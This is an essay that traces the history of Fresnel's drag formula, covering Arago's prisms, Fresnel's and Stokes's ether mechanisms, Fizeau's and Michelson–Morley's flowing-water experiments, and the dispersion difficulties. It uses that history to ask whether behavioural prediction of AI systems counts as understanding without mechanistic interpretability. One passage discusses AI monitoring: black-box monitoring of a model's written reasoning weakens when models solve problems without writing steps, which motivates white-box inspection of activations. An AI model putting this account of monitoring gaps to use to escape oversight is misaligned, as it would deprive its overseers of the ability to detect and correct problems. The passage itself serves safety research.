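# Fresnel's drag formula and AI interpretability: does correct prediction without a mechanism count as understanding?

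## The question and the background it needs

Fresnel's drag formula gives the speed of light inside a moving transparent material, such as water flowing through a pipe. The French physicist Augustin Fresnel proposed it in 1818. In the formula, the moving material adds a fraction of its own speed to the speed of the light, and this fraction depends only on how strongly the material bends light. Physicists tested the formula for the rest of the century, and it agreed with every measurement of the effect that their instruments could make, but they did not agree on why it worked. Nearly all of them believed that light waves travelled in an invisible medium, the ether, and every description of what the ether did inside moving glass or water had problems. According to *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* (Janssen and Stachel, 2004), the usual attitude by the second half of the century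 was that a theory with an ether at rest had to include the formula, whatever physical process lay behind it.

Did the people who used the formula understand what they were predicting? The French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau saw the difficulty as soon as he had measured the effect in flowing water. In *On the Effect of the Motion of a Body upon the Velocity*, he wrote that his result should lead physicists to adopt Fresnel's hypothesis about the ether, "or at least" the law that Fresnel had drawn from it. He expected that many of them would still find the hypothesis "extraordinary and, in some respects, improbable".

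Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question. They can often predict what an AI system will do from its past behavior, without explaining the computation inside it. If these predictions keep coming true, is anything still missing, and does it matter?

### Light, ether and moving water

Light changes direction when it passes at a slant from air into water. In the wave theory of light, this bending, called refraction, occurs because light travels more slowly in water than in air. The refractive index of a material, written n, is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material. It is about 1.33 for water, 1.5 for common glass and 1.0003 for air. Snell's law gives the amount of bending: sin i = n sin r, where i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the corresponding angle inside the material. For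 a ray entering still water at i = 30 degrees, r is about 22 degrees. The index varies slightly with colour. This variation, called dispersion, is why a prism spreads white light into a spectrum.

Sound needs a substance such as air to travel through, and 19th-century physicists assumed that light waves also needed a medium, which they called the ether. Since light reaches the Earth from distant stars, they reasoned that the ether must fill all of space. They wanted to know whether the Earth carried the ether along as it moved or passed through it without disturbing it.

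Astronomy seemed to supply the answer. To see a star directly overhead, an astronomer has to tilt the telescope in the direction of the Earth's motion, as someone walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella forward. The angle, called stellar aberration, is about 20 arcseconds, or 1/180 of a degree, and depends on the ratio of the Earth's orbital speed to the speed of light, v/c, which is about 1/10,000. This explanation extends easily to the wave theory only if the ether stays still while the Earth moves through it, because any current in the ether would carry the light sideways and change the angle. In 1804 the English physicist Thomas Young concluded that the ether passes through solid matter with little or no resistance.

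An ether at rest created a new difficulty, which Janssen (2013) describes in *The drag coefficient from Fresnel to Laue*. If Snell's law holds for an observer at rest in the ether, it should fail slightly for an observer on the moving Earth, by an amount of order v/c. Nobody ever found such a failure. François Arago, a French astronomer who at the time thought of light as a stream of particles, had already looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on starlight passing through a prism. He expected the angle to change by about six arcseconds but saw no change. Historians disagree about whether experiments of the time could detect so small an effect. Weinstein (2025), in *From Drag to Invariance*, considers it too small for the instruments Arago had in 1810, whereas Janssen writes that optical experiments of the early 19th century were already accurate enough. The difficulty did not depend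 on Arago's result alone, because later refraction experiments also found no effect.

Fresnel removed it by supposing that moving glass or water carries light along to some extent. The drag coefficient, f, is the fraction of the material's speed that the light gains. For light travelling in the same direction as the flow, an observer standing beside the pipe would measure a speed of

c/n + f v

where c/n is the speed of light in the material at rest and v is now the speed of the material. Suppose that water flows at seven metres per second, roughly the speed in Fizeau's experiment. Light in still water covers about 225,000 kilometres per second. With a coefficient of 0, the flow makes no difference to the light. With a coefficient of 1, the light gains the full seven metres per second, like a passenger walking forward on a moving train. A coefficient of one half would give it three and a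 half. Light sent against the flow loses whatever light sent with the flow gains.

Fizeau connected these values with three ideas about the ether inside a transparent body. If the ether is entirely free of the body, the coefficient is 0. If it sticks to the body's molecules and moves with them, the coefficient is 1. If the body holds on to some of the ether and the rest stays behind, the light should gain a fraction of the body's speed, though Fizeau admitted that this consequence was less obvious than the other two. Fresnel's value is

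f = 1 − 1/n²

For water the coefficient is about 0.44, so the light in the example gains about three metres per second, roughly one part in seventy million of its speed. For air the coefficient is less than 0.001.

The formula is accurate to first order in v/c, meaning that it includes effects proportional to v/c but ignores those proportional to (v/c)². For the Earth's motion, (v/c)² is about one hundred-millionth, and no optical experiment could come close to detecting an effect that small until the 1880s.

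The popular version of this history, in which Fresnel had a formula and no mechanism at all, is inaccurate, because he proposed a mechanism together with the formula. The main dates are these:

- 1810: Arago finds that the Earth's motion has no visible effect on the refraction of starlight in a prism.
- 1818: Fresnel, in a letter to Arago, gives the drag formula and a picture of the ether to support it.
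- 1846: George Gabriel Stokes, a physicist at Cambridge, suggests a different picture that yields the same formula.
- 1851: Fizeau sends light through flowing water and measures an effect close to Fresnel's value.
- Early 1870s: Wilhelm Veltmann shows that each colour needs its own coefficient, and Éleuthère Mascart finds the same for the two rays into which some crystals split light.
- 1886: Albert Michelson and Edward Morley repeat Fizeau's experiment in the United States with better apparatus.
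- 1892: The Dutch physicist Hendrik Antoon Lorentz derives the formula from electromagnetic theory, with an ether that does not move.
- 1895: Lorentz derives it again, in a few lines and without the detailed model of matter.
- 1907: Max Laue derives it from the rule for adding velocities in Einstein's special theory of relativity.

Stokes admired Fresnel's theory but disagreed with its account of the ether. In his 1846 paper, *On Fresnel's Theory of the Aberration of Light*, he called the theory "really very remarkable", but he changed its central assumption about how moving glass carries the ether. Fresnel had assumed that the glass carries some of the ether at the glass's full speed, while Stokes assumed that it carries all the ether inside it at a fraction of that speed. An experimenter who measured only the speed of the light could not have told which account was right.

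### What a neural network is, and what its weights leave unexplained

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one set of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. Each basic unit multiplies several input numbers by stored values called weights, adds the products, and applies a fixed function to the total, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Programmers choose this arrangement but not the weights. They start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure its error, and let an automatic procedure adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating this over a very large number of examples is called training.

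A language model is a neural network trained on text. Large models have billions of weights. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, usually by examining their internals. Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number and follow every multiplication, a kind of access physicists never had to the ether. But the numbers come without labels, and nobody wrote them with a purpose in mind. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design the training process but mostly do not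 understand the mechanisms it produces. A mechanism, here as in physics, consists of the parts of a system and the interactions among them that produce its behaviour.

Anyone with complete access to the weights can run the network and get its exact output, but this is only another observation of its behaviour and does not settle the matter. A person who has checked all the arithmetic behind one answer still does not know which parts of the network mattered to that answer, and can learn what the network would do with a different question only by running it again. For many questions about safety, that is too late, or nobody can stage the relevant situation beforehand.

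Suppose a language model can add two-digit numbers. A researcher gives it a thousand sums and finds that it usually goes wrong when both columns need a carry. She can then predict which new sums are likely to fail. This is a behavioural prediction, a forecast of a system's outputs made only from its past inputs and outputs. A second researcher looks inside the network and proposes that one group of units adds the last digits while another handles the carry. This is a mechanistic account, a description of the internal computation that produces the behaviour, and he can test it by changing the internals. If he disables the units that supposedly handle the carry, sums with a carry should fail and the others should still come out right. Researchers call any deliberate change to the internals an intervention, and the removal of a part an ablation. If a different set of sums fails, that is evidence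 against his account, even if it matched every answer the intact model gave.

The first researcher's rule may be as accurate as the second researcher's account on two-digit sums, and it takes much less work to obtain. The difference between them may show only when the inputs change. Sums like the thousand she tested are in-distribution for her rule, meaning they resemble the cases she fitted it on. Twelve-digit sums, or sums written out in words, differ systematically from those cases and are out-of-distribution. Her rule might still hold there, but the thousand tests are little reason to expect it. Fizeau made a comparable change of conditions when he took Fresnel's formula from refraction on the moving Earth to water pumped through tubes in a laboratory, and the formula held.

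Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. By this standard, the physicists who used Fresnel's formula while doubting every picture of the ether did not understand the effect, however good their predictions were. Whether this standard is fair is open to dispute, since it makes knowledge of mechanisms part of understanding by definition.

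The two largest research groups in the field to have restated their aims have both moved away from complete mechanistic accounts.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

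Lindsey says one reason for the change is a growing concern about black-box methods, in which people monitor a model by reading its answers and written reasoning. Newer models can do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems with no written steps. The team therefore wants better white-box methods, which inspect the activations, the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. These methods may detect a problem even when nobody can fully explain how the network works.

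### Reliable, explanatory, or good enough to act on

In arguments about prediction and understanding, people often conflate three questions: whether a prediction is reliable, whether it explains anything, and whether it is enough to act on.

Reliability concerns how often a prediction comes true, how closely, and over what range of conditions. More measurements can settle much of this. In *Influence of Motion of the Medium on the Velocity of Light*, Michelson and Morley found a drag coefficient for water of 0.434, with a possible error of ±0.02. Fresnel's formula gives 0.437. Accepting that agreement doesn't require a view on the ether.

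Michelson and Morley took the agreement as support for Fresnel's hypothesis about the ether. They concluded that the ether is "entirely unaffected by the motion of the matter which it permeates". The following year, in *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, they wrote that Fresnel's hypothesis "must be considered as fully proved", in spite of its "seeming improbability". But they had measured only the speed of light in moving water, and had inferred the state of the ether from it. Relativity later explained the same measurement without an ether, so their conclusion was abandoned even though the measurement was still accepted. Fizeau had been more careful, though he too counted the law's success as a strong argument for the hypothesis behind it. The success does give the hypothesis some support, but several hypotheses can lead to the same law, as Stokes had already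 shown.

Whether a prediction is enough to act on depends on how it will be used and how much harm an error would do. Fresnel's formula implied that, to first order in v/c, an observer on the Earth could apply Snell's law as if the Earth were at rest. A telescope maker could therefore ignore the Earth's motion without knowing what the ether was doing inside the lens. In AI, a forecast that fails once in a thousand cases may be good enough for a model that drafts letters for a person to check, but may be unacceptable for a system that can delete hospital records. Even an unreliable forecast can justify a precaution that takes little effort, such as asking a person to approve a step that the system will probably get right.

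The telescope maker lost nothing by being wrong about the ether, because the lenses still worked. A company that lets an AI system control other computers because the system has performed well so far has more to lose if the next situation is unlike the earlier ones. Experiments can test whether mechanistic accounts make forecasts more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. If they do, the company has a practical reason to want one.

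## How Fresnel reached the formula and what mechanism he proposed

Fresnel wrote his 1818 letter to answer a question from Arago. Arago had found only an awkward explanation of his null result in the particle theory of light, and he asked whether the wave theory could explain it better.

### Arago's prisms

In the particle theory, glass attracts the particles of light as they arrive and so bends their path. The faster the particles move relative to the glass, the less their path should bend. The historian of physics Whittaker, in *Augustin Fresnel*, reports that Robison and Wilson had already applied this reasoning and expected a telescope's focal length to increase when it pointed at a star towards which the Earth was moving.

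Arago chose a prism because it was far more sensitive than aberration to differences in the speed of light. Light travelling one-twentieth faster than usual would change the aberration angle by only one arcsecond, which no instrument of the time could detect. In his first prism, he expected a speed difference of only one part in 10,000 to produce a shift of six arcseconds.

Ferraro and Sforza describe in *Arago (1810)* how Arago made the observations. He mounted an achromatic prism, designed not to spread light into colours, on the front lens of a telescope. On 19 and 27 March he used a 24-degree prism and compared each star's apparent position through it with its known position. On 8 October he used a better instrument and a larger prism that covered only half the lens, so he could observe the same star both directly and through the prism.

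The Earth moves towards stars that cross the meridian, the north–south line overhead, at about six in the morning, and away from those that cross it at about six in the evening. Its speed should therefore add to the relative speed of light from the morning stars and subtract from that of light from the evening stars, so the two should differ by twice the Earth's speed. Arago expected the deviations of the two groups to differ by 12 arcseconds in March and 28 in October. He found no such pattern, and wrote that "the rays of all stars are subjected to the same deviations". The October observations make it harder to attribute the null result to poor precision, as Weinstein does, because the expected difference was more than twice as large as in March and the instrument was better.

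Arago concluded that stars send out particles at many different speeds, and that the eye responds only to those within a narrow range. An observer would then see only light of nearly the same relative speed, whichever way the Earth moved. He was unsure about the wave theory because he found its account of refraction too difficult to calculate with.

### The value that the null result requires

Fresnel first considered the easiest explanation, that the Earth carries all the ether around it. A prism on the Earth would then be at rest in the local ether, and the Earth's motion would have had no effect for Arago to detect. But Fresnel could not see how to explain aberration on that assumption. He supposed instead that the ether passes freely through the Earth and picks up very little of the Earth's velocity, perhaps a hundredth at most.

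This made Arago's result a problem again. If the ether does not move with the Earth, a prism on the Earth moves through it at about 30 kilometres per second. While a wave crosses the glass, the far side of the prism moves too, so the wave reaches it a little earlier or later than it would in a prism at rest. The direction of the emerging light should therefore depend on the Earth's motion.

Janssen and Stachel work out how much of its own speed the glass would have to give the light to hide this effect. They use a simpler arrangement than a prism, a tube pointed at a star directly overhead. The Earth carries the tube sideways at speed v, so the astronomer tilts it by the aberration angle, which is v/c in radians. Light that enters at the centre of the top then stays on the tube's axis all the way down. This happens because the light and the tube move at the same speed away from the fixed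 line in the ether where the axis lay when the light entered. The light travels at speed c and at an angle v/c to this line, so it moves away from the line at c × v/c = v, which is also the tube's speed.

Now fill the tube with glass that has flat ends, perpendicular to the axis. For someone at rest in the ether, the light meets the top surface at a slight angle, v/c, and bends. For angles this small, Snell's law becomes i = n r, so inside the glass the angle between the light and the fixed line is only v/(nc). The light also slows to c/n. It now moves away from the line at

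(c/n) × v/(nc) = v/n²

The tube still moves at v, but with n = 1.5 the light moves sideways at only 44 per cent of that speed, so it comes out behind the centre of the tube.

An observer travelling with the tube would find this strange. From that point of view the light arrives perpendicular to the glass, and Snell's law predicts that it should go straight through. If the Earth's motion has no effect on refraction, it does go straight through, and the moving glass has to supply the missing sideways speed. Writing this contribution as f v, where f is the drag coefficient, gives

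v/n² + f v = v

or, in the form that Janssen and Stachel use,

v/c = n²(1 − f) v/c

Both sides are equal only if

f = 1 − 1/n²

The calculation assumes nothing about what the ether does inside the glass. It uses the ether outside only as the frame in which light travels at c and Snell's law holds for glass at rest. Its other inputs are geometry, the ordinary addition of velocities, and the null result. Janssen writes that the extra velocity is needed "no matter how one envisions this ether drag". The argument establishes how much speed the light must gain, but not why moving glass would provide it.

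Arago had studied light striking moving glass prisms but had not tried a glass-filled telescope. The derivation therefore assumes that his result holds for other pieces of moving glass, including the filled tube. Without any drag, the astronomer would have to tilt a filled tube by n² times the usual angle, or about 36 arcseconds for water instead of 20. In *On the relative motion of the earth and the luminiferous æther*, Michelson and Morley gave a smaller figure of four-thirds the usual angle because they counted only the slower speed of light in water and left out the bending at the surface. Fresnel predicted in his letter that filling the telescope with water would make no difference, and the English astronomer George Airy confirmed this in 1871.

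Fresnel's own calculation dealt with a prism. In Whittaker's account, starlight enters the front face perpendicularly, travelling in the same direction as the prism, and bends only as it leaves through the sloping back face. If a prism at rest would turn the light through an angle δ, then with Fresnel's coefficient the prism's motion changes this angle by (v/c) sin δ. The telescope behind the prism is also moving, and the resulting aberration shifts the apparent direction by the same amount the other way. The two shifts cancel, so the observer sees neither. For a prism that turns light through 10 degrees, each shift is between three and four arcseconds.

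### Fresnel's mechanism: carrying only the extra ether

Fresnel also offered a reason why moving glass should add this fraction of its speed. A wave in an elastic material travels at √(T/ρ), where T is the elastic force and ρ is the density. Fresnel assumed that the ether has the same elasticity inside glass as outside. Light travels n times more slowly in glass at rest, so the ether there has to be n² times as dense. For water, with n = 1.333, that is 1.777 times the density outside.

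He then assumed that a moving body carries along only the ether it has in excess of the surrounding density. Take the density outside as 1. A moving body contains ether of density n², of which n² − 1 travels with it at speed v, while the remaining 1 stays where it is and the body passes through it. The average velocity of the ether inside the body is

((n² − 1) × v + 1 × 0) / n² = (1 − 1/n²) v

Fresnel finally assumed that light passing through this mixture gains the mixture's average velocity, which is that of its centre of gravity. Fizeau thought the mechanical argument for this step "very probable".

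In water flowing at seven metres per second, for example, 0.777 parts of the ether out of every 1.777 move with the water and the rest stand still. The ether's average speed is about 3.1 metres per second, and the light's speed increases by that amount.

The same rule gives these values for water, a common glass and air. The last column shows how much speed light would gain from each material if the material moved with the Earth at 30 kilometres per second in the same direction as the light.

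| Material | n | Ether density inside (outside = 1) | Drag coefficient f | Speed gained by the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1.333 | 1.777 | 0.437 | 13.1 km/s |
| Glass | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.556 | 16.7 km/s |
| Air | 1.0003 | 1.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.018 km/s |

The theory depends on the small value for air. Starlight passes through the atmosphere before it reaches a telescope, and the atmosphere moves with the Earth. If air carried light along at nearly the air's own speed, the light would already share the Earth's motion when it arrived, and astronomers would hardly need to tilt their telescopes.

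Fresnel's mechanism depends on the assumption that light travels more slowly in glass because the ether there is denser. If he had instead attributed the slower speed to a weaker elastic force, with the density unchanged, light would still travel at c/n in glass at rest, and ordinary refraction would be the same. But the glass would have no excess ether to carry, so the drag coefficient would be zero and Arago should have seen an effect.

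### Stokes's alternative

Fresnel's picture requires two kinds of ether in the same piece of glass, one that moves with the glass and one that does not. Stokes kept the density rule but made all the ether inside the glass move together. Whittaker describes this as a flow in which ether enters the moving body at the front, is immediately compressed, passes through, and expands again as it leaves at the back.

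The speed follows from the fact that ether does not pile up anywhere. For someone riding on the body, ether of density 1 streams towards the front face at speed v. Inside, the density is n², so the same amount can pass through each second at the lower speed v/n². The ether inside therefore drifts backwards through the body at v/n² while the body moves forward at v. Relative to the ether outside, it moves forward at

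v − v/n² = (1 − 1/n²) v

When the water moves at seven metres per second, all the ether in it drifts back relative to the water at about 3.9 metres per second, so the ether moves forward at about 3.1. Fresnel had reached the same speed as an average, with some of the ether moving at seven metres per second and the rest standing still.

In both accounts, the ether in a moving body has the same density and average velocity, and light gains that average velocity. They therefore predict the same speed of light in any transparent body moving at any speed, and so the same bending in a prism and the same angle for a telescope. To choose between them, a physicist would have needed other evidence about the ether, such as a sign that part of it stood still inside moving glass.

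Both men also assumed that if matter carries light along, it must carry the ether along too. The null result requires only that the light gains speed. According to Janssen and Stachel, Lorentz seems to have been the first to explore the possibility that matter drags light but not the ether, near the end of the century.

### In what sense Fresnel fitted the formula

Fresnel fitted his formula in the sense that he chose his assumptions about the ether to give a result he already knew. He could not adjust constants to match measurements, as fitting usually means, because n comes from ordinary refraction in a body at rest and nobody had measured the speed of light in moving glass. Ferraro and Sforza write that he formulated the hypothesis to explain an existing null result. Fizeau had given a similar account, in which Fresnel proposed the hypothesis to satisfy both aberration and Arago's experiment.

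The idea that transparent bodies contain denser ether came from Young, and Fresnel made it precise. Fresnel added the rule that only the excess ether moves with the body. The main support for this rule was that it explained Arago's result, so that result could not serve as independent evidence for it.

Janssen and Stachel say it is "not clear how seriously Fresnel himself took this particular mechanism", but they have no doubt that his main reason for introducing the coefficient was the range of phenomena it explained. In the letter, he discusses the ether as a real fluid that flows between the particles of matter, and he argues that water filling the spaces between particles would hardly obstruct it. This suggests that he saw the ether as more than an aid to calculation. But he could believe in the ether without being sure how glass divides it into a moving part and a resting part.

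The other predictions in the letter fit this reading. Besides the water-filled telescope, Whittaker lists Fresnel's conclusions that the Earth's motion does not shift the apparent positions of objects on the Earth, and that motion shared by the light source, apparatus and observer does not affect any refraction or interference experiment. All of these follow from the coefficient, whether one adopts Fresnel's picture of the ether or Stokes's.

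The formula also covered far more than the observations behind it, since it applied to any transparent material moving much slower than light. When Fizeau later set water flowing past a stationary observer, the formula already predicted the result and had no parameters that could be adjusted to fit a different one.

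## How the formula passed its tests while its mechanisms failed

Until 1851 the main evidence for Fresnel's formula was that the Earth's motion had no visible effect on refraction. Fizeau set out to measure the drag directly by moving a transparent substance past an observer at rest.

### Fizeau's moving air and water

Pumped water changes the speed of light by too small a fraction to notice, so Fizeau compared two beams instead of timing one. When two beams from the same source meet, they reinforce each other where crest falls on crest and cancel where crest falls on trough, producing a row of bright and dark bands. Delaying one beam by a whole wavelength moves the row sideways by the distance from one bright band to the next, and a delay of a tenth of a wavelength moves it by a tenth of that distance.

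Fizeau tried air first. He used a weighted bellows to drive it in opposite directions through two copper tubes about 1.5 metres long, at 25 metres per second or more, and sent one beam of light down each tube. If the light gained the full speed of the air, the bands should have moved by about 0.4 of their width. *Hypotheses on Luminous Ether and on an Experiment that Appears to Demonstrate*, another translation of his memoir, gives the shift calculated from Fresnel's formula as only two ten-thousandths of a band, which is too small to see. The bands did not visibly move, which ruled out full drag in air but fitted both Fresnel's small drag and no drag at all.

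Water bends light much more than air does, so under Fresnel's formula it should produce a visible shift. An earlier experiment by the French physicist Jacques Babinet seemed to count against any such change of speed. Fizeau found that the light in Babinet's arrangement also bounced off a moving mirror, which produced an equal and opposite effect. He then went ahead with the water experiment.

Fizeau placed two glass tubes side by side, each 1.4875 metres long and 5.3 millimetres wide inside, and connected their ends to four flasks. Compressed air pushed water from one flask through the first tube and into another flask at the far end, at about seven metres per second. The water in the second tube flowed the opposite way. He could reverse both currents at once by opening a different tap. He kept the tubes and flasks separate from the optical parts so that the moving water could not shake the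 mirrors or lenses.

Sunlight entered from the side, reflected off a partly transparent mirror and passed through two slits, which formed two beams. One beam went down each tube, and at the far end a telescope with a mirror at its focus sent each beam back through the other tube. Both beams therefore covered the same path in opposite directions, and a difference in temperature or pressure between the tubes delayed them equally. The effect of the current did not cancel, because one beam travelled with the water in both tubes and the other travelled against it.

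If each tube has length L and the water moves at speed v, the beam going with the water takes a time 2L/(c/n + fv), and the beam going against it takes 2L/(c/n − fv). Since fv is tiny compared with c/n, the difference is very nearly 4Ln²fv/c². Multiplying by c/λ, where λ is the wavelength of the light, turns this into a number of bands:

shift = 4Ln²fv / (cλ)

For Fizeau's tubes, with water moving at 7.059 metres per second and green light of 526 nanometres, the shift is 0.473 f. Fizeau's figures were slightly lower because he used the speed of light accepted at the time. MathPages' *Fresnel's Drag Coefficient and Dispersion* repeats the calculation with modern constants, and the last column below shows the results.

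| Assumption | Drag coefficient f | Shift Fizeau calculated | Shift with modern constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light gains none of the water's speed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fresnel's formula | 0.437 | 0.20 | 0.207 |
| Light gains all of the water's speed | 1 | 0.46 | 0.473 |

The bands moved as soon as the water did. Fizeau recorded 19 readings, some of them taken at lower speeds and scaled up to 7.059 metres per second. They ranged from 0.167 to 0.307 of a band, with a mean of 0.230. Reversing the current moved the bands by 0.46, from 0.23 on one side of their resting position to 0.23 on the other. The figure for full drag is also 0.46, but this is a coincidence. Fizeau worried that an observer who knew what to expect might see what he expected, so he kept changing the width of the bands, the speed of the water and the scale in his eyepiece so that he could not work out beforehand what a reading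 should be.

The result clearly excludes both no drag and full drag. It is somewhat higher than Fresnel's formula predicts, since 0.230 corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.49 instead of 0.44. The scatter of the 19 readings gives the mean an uncertainty of roughly 0.008, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap of nearly 0.03 between the observed and predicted shifts. Fizeau suspected that his figure for the speed of the water was too low. He had calculated the average speed across the tube, but the light passed through the middle, where water flows fastest. Nobody had worked out how the speed varied across such a tube, so he borrowed figures for open canals. Raising the speed by 10 to 20 per cent gave predicted shifts of 0.22 to 0.24.

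Fizeau's measurement also created a difficulty for Stokes's 1845 theory, in which the Earth carries along all the ether near its surface. The theory explained Arago's null result without a drag coefficient, which had been one of its main attractions. Janssen and Stachel point out that after 1851 its supporters had to add the coefficient anyway to account for the speed of light in moving water.

### Further tests and the range they covered

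Thirty-five years later, Michelson and Morley wrote that there was still "a general doubt" about Fizeau's results or his reading of them. They asked for specific objections and received none, so they made their own list. They concluded that Fizeau's two beams had not followed exactly the same path, because a tilted glass plate in front of one beam moved the bands. The water had reached its top speed only for an instant, and the narrow tubes had let little light through. Fizeau had also guessed the water's speed at the centre of the tubes.

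Their own apparatus addressed each of these points. A half-silvered glass split the light and sent the two halves around the same loop in opposite directions. Even a lighted match held in the path did not move the central band. The water came down from a tank in the attic, about 23 metres above, and flowed for about three minutes through brass tubes more than five times as wide as Fizeau's. They measured the flow at different distances from the centre with a small pressure gauge and found that the speed in the middle was 1.165 times the average. If the same ratio held in Fizeau's tubes, his coefficient would fall from 0.49 to about 0.42, slightly below Fresnel's value. This is only a rough check because his tubes were narrower, but it supports his explanation of the gap.

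Michelson and Morley used tubes about three and six metres long, with water moving at 5.7 to 8.7 metres per second. Scaled to a common length and speed, the shifts from their three series of measurements were 0.186, 0.184 and 0.180 of a band. Together, these gave the coefficient of 0.434 ± 0.02, which agrees well with the formula. The shift grew in proportion to the length of the tube, which it would not have done if, for example, the pressure of the water had been bending the glass ends. Michelson and Morley also tried air at 25 metres per second, and any shift was smaller than their probable error.

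Astronomers at Greenwich tested a different consequence of the formula. Airy had a telescope built whose tube could hold about 36 inches of water. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Zenith sector*, it was in use between February 1871 and July 1873. The observers pointed it at Gamma Draconis, a star that passes almost directly overhead at Greenwich. Without drag, the water should have increased the aberration, but Plummer (1909) reports that they saw no change.

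*How the Michelson and Morley experiment was reinterpreted by special relativity* (2024) describes Fizeau's and Airy's results as independent confirmations that seemed to make Fresnel's hypothesis less ad hoc. This description fits Fizeau's result better. Airy, like Arago, looked for a sign of the Earth's motion in refracted light and found none, as anyone who already trusted Snell's law to hold on the moving Earth would have expected. Fizeau made the water move relative to the observer and saw an effect of about the size Fresnel's formula predicted, whereas earlier tests had found no effect.

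Most of the other tests were like Arago's. In the 1860s, Martinus Hoek in the Netherlands and Lorenzo Respighi in Italy looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on refraction and found none. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell did a similar experiment and sent a paper on it to Stokes in 1864. Janssen and Stachel write that Maxwell withdrew the paper when Stokes told him that Arago had already done such work and that Fresnel had explained it.

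One apparent success did not fit with the rest. In 1859 Fizeau sent polarized sunlight, whose waves vibrate in a single plane, through a stack of tilted glass plates, which rotate that plane by an angle that depends on their refractive index. He compared light from the west with light from the east, so that the Earth carried the glass towards the light in one case and away from it in the other. He reported a slightly larger rotation for light from the west. In most cases this agreed "tolerably well" with a calculation based on Fresnel's hypothesis, though the values varied a good deal and he could not establish why. In 1874, after a long series of experiments, Mascart concluded that the Earth's motion does not appreciably affect optical phenomena, whether the light comes from the Sun or from a source on the Earth. The two conclusions cannot both be right. If Mascart's is right, Fizeau had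 matched a calculation to an effect that does not exist, which is easier to do when the measurements are noisy.

The evidence for the formula was therefore good but narrow. Physicists had measured the drag itself in water moving at less than ten metres per second, and had shown that in air it was too small to see. For glass and for telescope lenses, they relied on the absence of any effect from the Earth's motion at 30 kilometres per second. All of this evidence concerned first-order effects in v/c, not the second-order effects that Michelson and Morley looked for in 1887. Even in water, physicists had measured the drag only to within about 5 per cent. According to MathPages, a correction that Lorentz introduced in 1895 raises the predicted coefficient from 0.437 to 0.453 for the light used in the 1886 measurement, which is compatible with either value.

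The German physicist Woldemar Voigt judged this record severely in *Theorie des Lichtes für bewegte Medien* (1887). He wrote that theorists had tried extraordinarily often to derive the laws of light in moving bodies, although experimenters had reliably established only a few phenomena and understood the conditions of even fewer well enough for an exact comparison with theory.

### Colours, crystals and the speed of the ether

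The refractive index n in Fresnel's formula differs from colour to colour because of dispersion. Physicists at first took n to be the value for some average colour of starlight, but in the early 1870s Veltmann showed that they had to apply the formula to each colour separately.

Moving glass or water must give light the sideways speed that Arago's null result requires, and it must give violet light slightly more than red because violet bends more. If water gave every colour the sideways speed that suits red, red starlight in a water-filled telescope would show the normal aberration of about 20 arcseconds, but the astronomer would have to tilt the telescope nearly 0.4 arcseconds further for violet. The colours of a star would separate by an amount that depended on the Earth's motion through the ether.

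For the formula this was a small change, because it meant putting in a different n for each colour. For Fresnel's picture of the ether it was much more serious, because there n fixes both the density of the ether inside the water and its average speed. These are the values for water:

| | Red light | Violet light |
|---|---|---|
| Refractive index n | 1.331 | 1.343 |
| Ether density in the water (outside = 1) | 1.772 | 1.804 |
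| Drag coefficient f | 0.436 | 0.446 |
| Average speed of the ether in water flowing at 7 m/s | 3.05 m/s | 3.12 m/s |

When white light passes through the water, all its colours travel through the same place at once, so the ether there would need a different density and average speed for each colour. Stokes's version fails in the same way, because its ether would have to drift backward at 3.95 metres per second for red light and 3.88 for violet.

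Fresnel's mechanism still fails if the ether has a single density but its elastic force varies with colour. Red and violet could then travel at different speeds in still water, but moving water would carry the same excess of ether for every colour and so add the same speed to each. Veltmann had shown that the added speed differs by colour. The remaining possibility was a separate ether for each colour, and MathPages remarks that nobody ever found this very plausible.

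Mascart reached a similar conclusion with crystals. A crystal such as calcite splits a ray of light into two, the ordinary and the extraordinary ray, which travel through it at different speeds. He found that the formula holds for each ray with its own refractive index. In calcite, the ordinary ray has an index of about 1.66 and the extraordinary ray can have one as low as 1.49, so the drag coefficients are 0.64 and 0.55. If the crystal shares the Earth's motion, the ether inside it would have to move at about 19 kilometres per second for one ray and 16 for the other. The two rays can have the same colour, so even a separate ether for each colour would not have explained both speeds.

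The objection about colour came from asking what the ether would have to be doing if the formula was right for every colour. Nobody could have discovered the problem by pumping water through tubes with the apparatus of the time, because the coefficients for red and violet differ by 0.01, half the possible error that Michelson and Morley allowed in 1886. Pieter Zeeman measured the drag for individual colours only in the 20th century.

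Even in still water, Fresnel's explanation of refraction requires a separate ether density for each colour. Duncan and Janssen, in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, describe the drag problem as part of this more general failure to explain dispersion. According to Janssen, physicists finally gave up such theories because of anomalous dispersion, in which the refractive index falls over part of the spectrum instead of rising towards the violet. Early photographers had noticed it, but physicists paid little attention until the 1870s.

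### The law without the hypothesis

Fizeau had already separated Fresnel's law from the hypothesis behind it in 1851, when he asked physicists to adopt at least the law. He expected them to demand further experiments and a thorough mathematical examination before they accepted the hypothesis as "the real state of things". His caution proved justified twenty years later, when dispersion and double refraction counted against the hypothesis but left the law intact.

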